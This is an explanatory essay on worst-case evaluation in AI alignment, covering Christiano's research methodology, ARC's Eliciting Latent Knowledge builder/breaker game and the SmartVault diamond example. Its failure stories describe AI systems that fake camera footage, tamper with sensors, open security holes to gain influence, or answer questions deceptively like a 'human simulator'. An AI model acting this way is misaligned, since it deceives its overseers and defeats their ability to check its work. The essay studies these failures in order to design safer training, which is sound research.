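# Worst-case evaluation of alignment proposals: a research heuristic or a decision rule?

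## What the worst-case standard demands, and two ways to use it

Worst-case evaluation is a way of judging ideas in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. Researchers using it reject a proposed training method as soon as someone can describe one world, consistent with everything known, in which the method produces a dangerously misaligned AI. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, set out the approach in 2021. Such a rejection is a reason to repair the method or look for a better one. Whether it is also a reason not to build or release a system is a separate question, though people easily confuse the two.

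### A proposal and a world in which it fails

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano starts from a simple training method. An AI receives video from cameras and sends motor commands. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of commands. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly.

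Now suppose the predictive model becomes more accurate than the raters' own understanding of the world. Some of the plans available to the AI gain influence through steps that no human reviewer would recognize, such as changing configuration files to open a security hole and sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The AI can use that influence to fake what the cameras show, and the fake footage can look much better than any future the AI could actually bring about. Because the AI is searching for highly rated videos, it settles on a plan that covertly gathers resources and fakes the footage, even though the raters did their job honestly and nobody programmed it to deceive them.

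Christiano thought this outcome was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain and possibly a long time off. He rejected the method anyway, because the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world. That was enough for him to conclude that human ratings can't handle the worst plausible situation and to look for a method that can.

### The standard in words and in symbols

The ratings scheme is an alignment proposal, a described method of training or supervising an AI so that it does roughly what its developers intend. The failure is what Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. This is much narrower than error in general and excludes mistakes such as misreading a request or writing bad code. In the comments under his post, Christiano compared the failure to unzipping a malicious file and finding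 that the computer has started sending every keystroke to a remote server. Careful programmers should be able to rule that out whatever the facts about compression turn out to be, and he hoped the same would hold for an AI that works against its makers.

A proposal must also be competitive, which means that the resulting AI costs little more and performs little worse than the same AI trained without the safety method. Without this condition, a machine that did nothing would pass. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) requires that a solution use only a little more computation than training the AI without it. The paper is about training an AI to report what it knows, including what humans cannot check (ELK for short). It rejects one family of solutions, in which AI assistants explain to humans everything the main AI has learned, solely because training the assistants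 might take far more computation than training the main AI.

The remaining term is the data-consistent world, a description of how the AI and its surroundings work that our evidence doesn't rule out. The description needs only the details that matter to whether a training method works. It can omit who is president in 2024, for example, which Christiano and colleagues remark has no plausible bearing on the question. The world also doesn't have to be likely. Their test world contains an AI that reasons using a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. They grant that real networks will be messier, but such an AI is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a training method must not fail if the AI works that way, "regardless of how likely that is".

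With these pieces the standard fits on one line. Let *W* be the set of data-consistent worlds, let *R(p, w)* be how well proposal *p* turns out in world *w*, and let *t* be the lowest result anyone could accept, with no egregious misalignment and no crippling cost. Then *p* meets the worst-case standard if

*R(p, w) ≥ t* for every *w* in *W*.

A proposal fails if its result drops below *t* in even one world in *W*. Such a world is a counterexample if someone has described it in enough detail to check. The formula contains no probabilities, so a world in *W* with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being actual counts exactly as much as one with an even chance.

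Meeting a fixed threshold in the worst case differs from having the best worst case among the available options. Commenters discussed this distinction under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. One observed that the option with the least bad worst case will usually still be unacceptably bad, and that people need an acceptable one. Another replied that meeting a fixed threshold in the worst case is necessarily harder than meeting it on average.

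A proposal that actually meets the worst-case standard also meets the same bar on average, because an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. If *R(p, w)* is at least *t* in every world, then the probability-weighted average, Σ *P(w) R(p, w)*, is also at least *t*, whatever the probabilities are. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a proposal scores 100 in worlds with a combined probability of 99% and 0 in the remaining 1%, and the bar is 60. Its average is 99, well above the bar, but it fails the worst-case standard because its lowest score is 0. Failing the worst-case standard therefore doesn't show whether a proposal would pass on average.

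No one can check all of *W*. In practice, a proposal survives when people have tried hard to think of a plausible failure and found none. A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that this is weaker than there being no failure to find. Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments, backed by years of trying and failing to tell a failure story, rather than a literal proof of safety.

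The right width for *W* is also partly a matter of judgment. Another commenter described five standards of increasing strictness and placed Christiano's third. Under the first, developers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how their scheme works. Under the second, they look hard for failures and are satisfied if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. Under Christiano's, they are satisfied only if they can find no plausible failure. The fourth standard rules out any failure that is even logically and physically possible, and the fifth also requires a written argument for safety from concrete premises, each very probably true. Christiano replied that he saw no firm line between plausible and possible. He treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. When he thinks alignment depends on an assumption about the world, he allows himself to state it explicitly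 and rule out stories that violate it.

Christiano had been thinking this way for some time before he wrote it down. He recalled that a former colleague at OpenAI worried less about the same problems, partly because the colleague wanted something good enough to work in practice. The ELK report of December 2021 turned the approach into a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a world in which it fails. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* explains that ARC later dropped most of the methods in that report, but ARC kept the worst-case standard. It now looks for formal explanations of what neural networks do, and wants every possible behavior to have one, because otherwise the method would not work in the worst case.

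### One verdict, three questions

The human-ratings scheme was judged by the world in which the AI fakes the footage. People might want to use that verdict to answer any of three questions: whether the idea has a flaw, what a researcher should study next, or whether a company should release a system trained this way.

The scheme was supposed to avoid egregious misalignment whatever the facts turned out to be. The counterexample is a set of facts under which it doesn't, and that is enough to show the scheme is flawed. The probability of those facts is irrelevant, just as it's irrelevant how rarely anyone encounters the number that refutes a general claim in arithmetic.

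The verdict helps a researcher choose what to study next, but it doesn't settle the choice. Christiano took it as a reason to look at AI assistants that would point out consequences the raters had missed. Someone else could respond to the same failure by running experiments on when trained systems start to tamper with their own feedback. Either project could turn out to be more useful. Used this way, the standard is a research heuristic, a fallible guide to which ideas to examine, repair or drop next. If it leads a researcher to drop a good idea, the loss is real, but someone can return to the idea later.

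Deciding whether to release a system requires information that the worst-case formula leaves out. Suppose a company has trained a system on human ratings and can release it, release it to a few customers under close monitoring, or keep it in-house. The company needs some idea of how probable the camera-faking world is, how much damage would follow there, and whether it would notice trouble in time to stop it. It also needs to know what happens if it holds back, since a rival may then release something worse. Now suppose one proposal fails only in a world with a probability of one in a thousand, and a second fails in a world with a probability of nine in ten. Both get the same mark under the worst-case standard, but it would be very odd for a company that had to use one of them to treat them as equals.

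The company needs a decision rule, which picks one of the available actions given what is known and what is at stake. The worst-case standard gives a proposal a pass or a fail, whereas a decision rule has to pick an action even when every option fails in some case. One can build a decision rule out of worst cases (the familiar example is maximin, which picks the action whose worst outcome is best), but that rule needs a separate defense.

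People make the same mistake when they discuss pessimism in general. Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* because he thought alignment researchers had several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and kept conflating them. He ends with Mary Phuong's proposal to sort the reasons under two questions: when should you believe things will go badly, because they in fact will, and when should you focus on worlds where things go badly? The first question is about how likely the possibilities are, while the second is about which ones to work on, and it can be sensible to work on a possibility you think is unlikely. For example, cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though they don't assume that one usually does.

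Shlegeris admits that he mistakenly reasoned about the training process as if it were a hostile AI. A misaligned AI that is searching for a way past its overseers will use any gap they leave, so closing only some of the gaps achieves little. But the training process, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, isn't trying to hurt anybody. The mere existence of dangerous networks among those that training could produce therefore shows very little, and what matters is how common they are.

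Phuong's questions don't include whether the company should release, but they show what that decision depends on. The company has to start with how likely it thinks things are to go badly, then consider the stakes and the alternatives. A researcher's decision to focus on the camera-faking world is not evidence of that likelihood, because she might have chosen that world for being simple to think about.

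### How far Christiano and ARC go

The labels "research heuristic" and "decision rule" are an interpretation of what Christiano and ARC wrote. Their texts describe a way of working and don't offer a theory of action, but several things in them support the heuristic reading. For example, ARC acknowledges on its page *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic AI models, so some of the ideas it rejects could work. That drawback is tolerable in a procedure for searching through many ideas quickly, but it would be a strange thing to concede about a rule for deciding what anyone may build.

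In *My research methodology*, Christiano also calls the paper exercise an important first step, but he wants experiments to go on in parallel. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and that empirical work is all that matters. Christiano and colleagues describe a solution that appears to work on paper as "ready to start being tested in practice". Christiano would want more than a paper solution before deploying such a method where failure would be catastrophic. Asked in the comments what he would want, he gave a long list that included proofs of key properties where proofs are possible, inputs designed to provoke bad behavior, and extensive tests of versions trained under deliberately bad conditions.

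Christiano bases his most recent account of his priorities on probabilities. In *Returning to ARC*, the 2026 post announcing his return as the center's executive director, he puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. That would be enough to reject them under the worst-case standard, but Christiano calls the research on them great work and says it makes sense for many people to focus on it. He presents ARC as a "backup plan" with roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut overall risk from, say, 20% to 19.6%. On this reasoning, the worst case helps define what the backup must withstand, but whether the backup is worth pursuing depends on the odds.

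The closest thing to an explicit statement of the distinction comes from outside ARC, in an exchange under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Demski warns against reading a breaker's objections as forecasts. He says that when alignment researchers raise the possibility that an AI will seize control of its own reward signal, they mean that reward signals can't rule this out, but newcomers mistake this for a confident prediction. He describes the whole game as something like "heuristic search", in which each objection revises a guess about which regions are worth exploring. His critic in the comments, Alex Turner (who posts as TurnTrout), distinguished having to act from still doing research. Turner wrote that if "game day were tomorrow" and researchers had to name a scheme, they should tally the probabilities, but that while they are still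 judging an approach's promise and can gather more evidence, they needn't treat their present uncertainty as fixed.

Demski still holds plans to a strict standard once the search is over. He counts AI safety among the fields that need highly rigorous plans, since humanity may get only one attempt, and he advises anyone without such a plan to build no powerful AI at all, if that's an option. He compares this to an untrained person who has a day to design a bridge and does best to hand in no design. A counterexample to a plan doesn't establish that the stakes are high or that there may be no second attempt, and Demski's advice about what to do depends on both.

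## Finding a world in which a proposal fails, and checking it

A counterexample can be mistaken. The world it describes may contradict itself, or the AI's behavior there may not be a failure. A researcher who accepts such a counterexample may drop a good idea. Christiano and colleagues set out a procedure for catching these mistakes and applied it to one example, an AI that guards a diamond.

### The SmartVault

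The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping burglars. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI is a small version of the human-ratings scheme. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI then picks the actions whose predicted footage people would rate highest. So it too can score well by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

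The owners could install more cameras and point some of them at the others. Christiano and colleagues consider that a good precaution but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against a clever enough plan and because they see a danger in needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

Suppose the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera. It could hardly do so without representing the rigging somewhere in its computation. Their own idea is therefore to train a reporter, a further component that uses this computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

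### The rules of the game

The hard part is training a reporter that answers honestly when nobody can check the answer. The builder and the breaker take turns at this problem, and each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a simplified world in which the training might go wrong.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope to get in that world.
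4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce there instead.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, either by asking for more detail until an inconsistency shows up or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument at step five, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another method.

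The builder, not the breaker, says what good behavior would look like. This matters because the breaker could otherwise win with a world in which good behavior was impossible, and we would learn nothing about the training method. Once the builder has described an honest reporter for the test world, the two sides can argue about the narrower question of whether training would find it.

Both players usually begin with rough ideas. The breaker tries to defeat a whole family of methods at once, such as every method that labels only the cases people are sure about. If that proves hard, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this informality to a mathematician leaving out steps of a proof that she expects she could write in full. If nobody can make a vague counterexample more precise when asked, they take that as a sign that they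 have trusted their intuitions too far.

### Round one: training on easy questions

The builder's opening proposal is to train the reporter only on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. During training a weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that people can't follow. This could work because the predictor already has to represent the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that representation into human language.

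In the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked variables that Christiano and colleagues use as their test world. Some variables may stand for familiar facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others for the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor sets the variables for the footage so far and the planned actions, computes the probabilities of everything else, and uses them to predict the footage to come. The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

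The builder hopes for a reporter that Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. It converts what the predictor has inferred into the variables that people use. For instance, the predictor might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variable and reports which of the person's values covers it.

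The breaker describes a different reporter, the human simulator. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. If a thief has left a convincing fake on the pedestal, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the video would think so.

A little notation shows why training can't separate the two. For a training case *x*, let *y(x)* be the label a person gives, *T(x)* the direct translator's answer and *H(x)* the human simulator's answer. The simulator copies the way people produce labels, so

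*H(x) = y(x)* for every training case *x*.

The translator's answer *T(x)* matches *y(x)* whenever the person is right, so if the labelers make no mistakes, the two reporters agree on the entire training set and get the same score. Their answers differ only where a person would be fooled, and the builder left those cases out of the training set because nobody could label them reliably. If a labeler mislabels a case that the predictor modeled correctly, the simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the translator.

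Christiano and colleagues reject the method because the builder has no argument that training would produce the translator. They don't claim it would produce the human simulator, only that it isn't obvious which reporter would come out. The breaker has shown that the bad reporter scores at least as well as the good one. This is stronger evidence than in the mistake Shlegeris confessed to, where he inferred danger from the mere existence of bad networks that training could produce. It doesn't show how often training would end up with the bad reporter, but it does mean that the score alone gives no reason to expect honesty. If the reporter is honest, something else about the training must be responsible.

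### Round two: taking labels from the operator

In round one the labelers knew only what an observer could see. The builder now proposes that a trusted person run the vault by hand, try to fool the observers, and supply the labels, since the operator knows what they were trying to do. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that there was no tampering. A reporter that copies the observer now gives wrong answers during training, while the direct translator tries to give the right ones.

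The breaker responds with a better simulator. The operator's plan uses only human concepts, and an observer could follow it if it were explained. So the breaker imagines a reporter that reasons with human concepts but much more thoroughly than any human. It checks for all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. Doing this perfectly would take an impossible amount of computation, so Christiano and colleagues settle for a reporter that reasons as well as it can. This reporter still makes mistakes in training, but only when the operator's trick also fools the predictor. The direct translator makes the same mistakes in those cases, so the training data again don't favor it over the simulator.

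The difference appears later, when the AI finds an attack that no operator could have devised. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that uses transistor physics people don't understand to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the thorough simulator would miss it because the human concepts it reasons with don't cover that physics.

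### Round three: AI-assisted science

If gaps in human knowledge are the problem, the builder can try to fill them. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results until the operator understands the vault as well as the AI does. Researchers have suggested several ways to train such assistants safely, most of which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to evaluate. These suggestions have their own problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they all work. A counterexample that still works under this assumption applies to every version of the idea, so the breaker doesn't need to attack each one separately.

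The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, while scientists extend theirs through changes that they understand. The breaker objects that nothing guarantees both processes will reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues ask readers to imagine a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, alongside a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model could easily take much more computation to train.

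Assistants that could teach people everything the predictor knows might therefore need far more computation than the predictor, which would make the proposal uncompetitive. The builder can limit the assistants' computation, but then people learn only part of what the predictor knows. The bad reporter in this round reasons as well as possible with the concepts people and their assistants can acquire within that limit. As far as anyone can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it misses any tampering that relies on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

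This round depends more on a factual guess than the first two. The human simulator in round one fits its labels by construction, but the breaker's case in round three works only if explanation takes far more resources than prediction. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible and don't try to show that it's true. A builder who could show that explaining a predictor's knowledge always takes only slightly more resources than prediction would win the round at step five.

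### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

An AI that gives a wrong answer hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. It may have misread the question, or it may not know. To win a round, the breaker has to show that the AI gave a bad answer despite knowing better, and Christiano and colleagues split this into three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
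- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that people can easily understand, and the situation should be a central example and not a borderline one.
- It knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event didn't happen.

Replacing the diamond with a fake meets all three conditions. A model that can predict how people use words like "diamond" and "still in the room" understands the question. The answer is clear, because somebody has taken the diamond out of the building. And the model must have taken the fake into account to predict that the camera would show a diamond. By contrast, when the operator in round two fools the predictor itself, the direct translator's wrong answer doesn't count as a failure, because the third condition doesn't hold.

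Readers questioned the second condition in the comments on ARC's announcement of the report. Mark Xu, a co-author, wrote that there is no ambiguity about whether a situation contains a diamond, even where it is ambiguous whether a person could detect it. Ramana Kumar doubted that one could be ambiguous without the other, though he said this might depend on which observations one counts. Charlie Steiner worried that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, so an AI under pressure to find loopholes might find them there. ARC conceded in reply that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". It was comfortable using the notion to judge particular counterexamples, because current methods fail in cases where nobody would argue about the answer. It added that the counterexamples might have problems it hadn't recognized, and invited people to look for them.

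The third condition caused a harder dispute in the same comments. One reader proposed measuring the distance between the AI's picture of a situation and a person's, so that two situations count as close when they lead to the same predictions whatever happens next. Another commenter, playing the breaker, described a state in which the AI has connected the cameras and controls to a box that simulates everything a person would expect to see. The proposed measure puts that state at zero distance from one in which the diamond is safe. The reader answered that a model that predicts exactly the same things about both states is equivalent to one that believes they're the same state, so it has no knowledge of the difference to report. The breaker replied that the model does know about the tampering, because it caused it and had to reason about it to predict what would follow.

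Both have a point, and the disagreement is partly about timing. The model had to use the fact that the footage is false when it planned the swap, but it may no longer need that fact once the box is running. A counterexample of this type is therefore much stronger if the breaker can point to the step in the model's reasoning that used the fact the model later denies.

### One world is enough to refute, but not to confirm

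A commenter on *My research methodology* noticed that researchers in programming languages use the same logic to write programs automatically. They need a program that behaves correctly on every possible input, and checking every program against every input is hopeless. So they start with any candidate program and search for a single input that breaks it. If they find one, they add it to a list and look for a new program that handles everything on the list, and then they search for an input that breaks the new one. Alignment researchers want something of the same form:

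there is a proposal *p* such that, for every plausible world *w*, *p* is safe in *w*.

The loop splits this double search into two easier ones. The breaker looks for one world in which the current proposal fails, and the builder looks for a proposal that works in every world on a short list.

The analogy no longer holds when the search finds no failure. An automatic search for a bad input can end in a proof that none exists, and then the program is finished, but a human breaker can only report that they tried and thought of nothing. A sound counterexample is valid however hard the breaker tried, while the value of finding none depends on how hard they tried and on whether the dangerous worlds are easy for people to imagine.

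If nobody can break a proposal, Christiano expects researchers to try to explain why failure stories have become so hard to come up with. With luck, that explanation would grow into a strong argument for safety. A list of failed attacks is no substitute for the explanation, because even a long list may only reflect the limits of the attackers.

### How plausible the world has to be

Christiano's standard depends on what counts as a "plausible" failure story. Rohin Shah, a reader of *My research methodology*, asked how to tell when a story is good enough to make the researcher look for a new method. Christiano sets a low bar. A story counts until someone shows that it's implausible, so the burden of proof is on the builder.

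Shah was thinking of an early objection to iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising a powerful AI by delegating pieces of the job to AI assistants. Critics doubted that it could translate between two languages using people who knew only one of them. To Shah, the failure story that Christiano later published looked like a clearer and more general form of the same objection, so he asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he could probably always have told some story about how iterated amplification might fail. But in 2016 and 2017 it was unclear exactly what an AI needed to do to be safe in the worst case, and he had to work through many examples before he felt sure. So even the author of the method, with his low bar, took years to see how much a known objection mattered.

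A bar this low also raises the worry that every proposal fails automatically. In another exchange under the post, the author of a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* offered a story that seems to fit every method. The developers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else, and when that circumstance arises the AI does something terrible. Nothing we know rules this out. Christiano agreed that he starts from roughly this story, but he then wants to know what the rule of thumb is, why it did well in training, and how it leads the AI to kill someone. He counts a story as plausible only if all the details can be filled in plausibly, and sometimes they expose a contradiction and he has to backtrack. He may find, for instance, that some harmless model would have done even better in training, so there would be no reason to expect training to produce the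 dangerous one.

Filling in the details of a story is awkward when it involves a plan that humans can't understand. One commenter got around this by making all the characters less intelligent. In his version, dim goblins build an AI about as smart as an average human and reward it for assembling Ikea furniture. The goblins lose track of objects they can't see, so the AI switches off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door, and gets credit for making it. Readers can follow the whole plan and see why the goblins can't.

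No story can be complete, though. When a computer scientist shows that an algorithm is slow on a certain network of points and lines, she can write down every point and line. Christiano grants that nobody can do this for a story about the world, because too much is happening in it, and that traditional theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He adds detail for a limited number of steps and then admits that the story looks plausible enough. The newsletter's summarizer accepted this but didn't feel able to reproduce the judgment involved. According to *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, the ELK report and Christiano's post both describe the research loop only at a high level. If only a few people can tell a good failure story from a bad one, others can still check a finished counterexample, but they will struggle to check the decision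 to stop asking questions.

### A story that failed and came back

Christiano gives one example of a failure story that does not hold up when examined. It concerns imitative generalization, which is also the builder's next move in the SmartVault game. Because science may be too slow, the builder searches directly among models of the world that a person could use, perhaps with AI help, and picks the one that looks reasonable to the person and lets them make the best predictions.

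In the failure story that Christiano tells in *My research methodology*, the AI learns an extremely detailed model of the world in terms of something like atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they're made of, and it has an easy way to read the data it must predict, such as the bits in a computer, straight off the simulation. Anyone who wants to match its predictions must adopt all of the facts about atoms. But suppose they also want a statement *f* connecting the atoms to things people care about, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The search scores a picture of the world *z* by how plausible it is to begin with and how well it predicts the data *D*:

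score(*z*) = log *P(z)* + log *P(D | z)*.

Adding *f* can't raise the first term, because adding a claim to a list never makes the whole list more probable. It doesn't raise the second term either, because the atoms already predict the data. So nothing in the search favors including *f*, the one statement people need. The resulting model predicts the footage perfectly, but people can't use it to find out whether anyone has hacked the camera.

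Christiano checked the story and found it impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so a full simulation would have to include that computer in full detail. He describes his relief as temporary. The AI would have to treat some parts of the world in a rougher, higher-level way, but its concepts could still be finer than ours, or alien to us, and the same problem would return. The failure came from a mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours, together with a score that doesn't reward bridging it. The repaired story keeps both, so the failure didn't depend on the complete simulation. A builder who finds an inconsistency in a story has to ask whether the failure depended on it.

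Another reader couldn't see how this leads to an AI that deceives anyone. They expected people to notice that they couldn't use the model to predict anything they cared about, and to send the AI back to search again. The post has no direct reply, but Christiano's earlier story about AI assistants suggests one. If people refuse to use a model that they can't interpret, they lose the economic advantage of using it, and if they do use it, they can't tell whether a plan is bad. Both outcomes are failures under Christiano's standard. Someone who cares only about the danger, and would happily settle for a weaker model, can reasonably accept losing the economic advantage.

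Christiano and colleagues reach the same difficulty in the SmartVault, where the best model of the world may have no variable for a diamond. They don't think this ends the game. They compare the situation to receiving the code of our universe from the aliens who are simulating it. Working out the code by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but people who had the code and the running simulation might find the part that corresponds to a diamond much sooner, and might recognize it immediately. The builder has yet to describe how they would recognize that part, whatever the model looked like.

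### Are the imagined models too simple to matter?

Nobody expects a real neural network to be a tidy Bayes net or a simulation of atoms, and Christiano knows that this makes many people skeptical of the failure stories. The direct answer is that a worst-case method must work however the AI reasons, but that satisfies only people who already want a worst-case method. A company that wants a method for the networks it will actually train will ask why a failure in an imaginary network matters.

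*My research methodology* gives a second answer. Christiano expects powerful real networks to be messy but to include steps that resemble the simple ones, such as logical deduction or updating on evidence. He also hasn't seen an alignment proposal that works because a network is complicated. People are more likely to easily understand some part of a bigger, messier network, but less likely to easily understand every part, and one part they can't easily understand is enough for a dangerous plan. He also lets the builder throw out any story that depends on the AI being too weak, such as one where it can't understand roughly what people want. The models in the stories are simple in structure but very capable.

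Christiano and colleagues add that they tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. They would also find it strange if a reporter were honest with realistic predictors but failed with a Bayes net, where it's easy to describe what an honest reporter would do.

These are reasons to expect that failures in simple worlds will carry over, but they don't prove it. A network that learned from a lot of human writing might already have a usable concept of a diamond being in a room, and it might be easier to train the network to use that concept than to simulate a person. The test world leaves this possibility out. Christiano's procedure allows a builder to state it as an assumption, which researchers could then test on real networks. The Bayes net counterexample shows that the training method needs some such assumption, but whether the assumption is true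 remains open until someone tests it.

One commenter on the post had the opposite worry, that solutions would work on toy cases and then fail in practice. Christiano thinks this is the more likely way for simple and complex models to differ, and he plans to start with the simple cases and move on to the complicated ones later. A proposal that survives every toy case therefore still has to be tested on complicated ones.

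### Does the method need the understanding it tries to avoid?

The method is appealing partly because it is fast. In *My research methodology*, Christiano argues that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm could fail than to work out how the algorithm behaves in practice. The commenter who worried about toy cases found this misleading, because a proposal has to survive every plausible story. The commenter guessed that nobody could be sure of covering them all without understanding how trained models behave, which the method was supposed to let researchers put off.

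Christiano replied that researchers can move quickly until they find an algorithm whose failure stories are hard to think of, and that they were a long way from that point. He is right about the early rounds. In the SmartVault example, the breaker only had to understand one model, in a world chosen because it was easy to understand. Nobody had to know what a real predictor looks like to see that a reporter that thinks like the operator will match the operator's labels.

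The commenter is right that once researchers can find no more failure stories, someone has to decide how much evidence that absence provides, and thinking up more simple worlds will add less and less. Christiano calls it an open question how close researchers would then be to something that works, though he suspects they would have the right basic shape of an algorithm. He expects the practical work from then on to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

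## Choosing what to work on after a failure

A researcher with a sound counterexample knows that her method fails in one possible world, but she still has several reasonable options for how to spend the next few months.

### From a broken method to the next project

*My research methodology* describes how Christiano moves between a collection of methods and a collection of failure stories. When a method fails, he often tries to repair the part that broke, as when he gave the human raters AI assistants. He learns from a good failure story what the next method has to handle. He told Shah in the comments that he sees no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

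A story about how one method fails may also apply to similar methods. Christiano aimed his story about iterated amplification at a family of schemes in which AI helps people check AI, including debate, where two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In the story, the AI finds its picture of the world through a search too large to divide into pieces that an assistant could handle. If that's right, researchers don't have to test the schemes one by one. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski likewise asks breakers for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. He takes it as a good sign when a breaker offers only a fiddly technical objection, because a breaker who could show that the whole plan fails should have done so first.

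A broken method can also be useful as part of another method. People using imitative generalization may need help from assistants trained by amplification or debate to understand the AI's model of the world. Christiano therefore uses amplification within imitative generalization, which he hoped would fix amplification's main weakness. His counterexample showed that such assistants can't access everything a powerful AI has learned, but they may still give good advice about what they can access.

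Sometimes the researcher decides she can reasonably exclude the bad world, and she writes the exclusion down as an assumption. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the claim that people with well-behaved AI can gain as much influence over the future as an equally well-resourced group with badly behaved AI. Every assumption is another way for a plan to fail, so Demski wants few of them, each as plausible as possible. He suggests counting a "safety margin", the number of assumptions that can turn out false while some argument for safety still holds. If there are three assumptions and three arguments, and each argument relies on a different pair of assumptions, the margin is one. He adds that people can easily inflate the number by accepting weak arguments.

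A researcher has to decide how improbable a world must be before she can exclude it. Demski imagines a builder who assumes that at least one of several coins will come up heads, and a breaker who replies that they might all come up tails. Ten fair coins all come up tails about once in a thousand tries, which could be far too often if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is negligible. Demski also warns that an improbable counterexample may be the first of many. Shlegeris makes a similar point about a terrorist who joins the team labeling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't find this very likely, but he guesses that there are a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is a good reason to work on improbable failures, especially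 when one fix would address many of them.

If every method on the list looks doomed and he has no new ideas, Christiano tries to combine his failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts this as a second way for his research to succeed, because the account could show what further facts about the world any working method would have to rely on.

The best option depends on why the method failed. The SmartVault reporter that copies its labelers fits their labels by construction, so more labels of the same kind won't help and the researcher needs a different method. The objection to AI-assisted science depends on how much more computation it takes to explain a prediction than to make one, so measuring this may be more useful than devising another method.

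### What a method earns by surviving

Christiano thinks that if he has a precise algorithm and still can't find a failure story, researchers should implement it and see how it works. He says writing the code is, in a sense, the last step in making the method precise.

Researchers can't learn everything they need to know from theory. A theoretical argument might show that the safe version of a training problem is harder than the ordinary version by only a bounded amount, but leave open whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much. A developer would barely notice the first figure, while the second would rule the method out commercially. The method may also depend on AI models finding some task easy enough, such as predicting certain human preferences. Christiano considers this unusually simple to check, since later models can probably do any task that the models of 2021 could do.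 Researchers also have to collect the data, debug the code, and deal with the ways real training differs from the idealized version in the argument.

However, he doesn't want experimenters to wait for a proposal that survives worst-case evaluation. Teams need practice at making alignment techniques work, and experiments might reveal unforeseen dangers or facts that make the whole problem easier, either of which it would be better to learn early.

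### Why begin with the worst case?

Christiano's first reason for working this way is speed. The method also discards some good ideas, and whether the speed is worth that loss depends on which ideas are discarded. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, of which five would work in reality. A quick test on paper eliminates 90, including three of the five. Two of the remaining ten are good, so a researcher who picks one at random to develop has a 20% chance of picking a good one, up from 5%. The test helped her even though it discarded most of the good ideas, but if it had discarded good and bad ideas at the same rate, her chance would have stayed at 5%. The argument from speed therefore works only if ideas whose failures are easy to imagine tend to do worse in reality. Christiano believes they do, partly because he doubts that a method that can't handle simple reasoning will handle complicated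 reasoning, but nobody has measured it.

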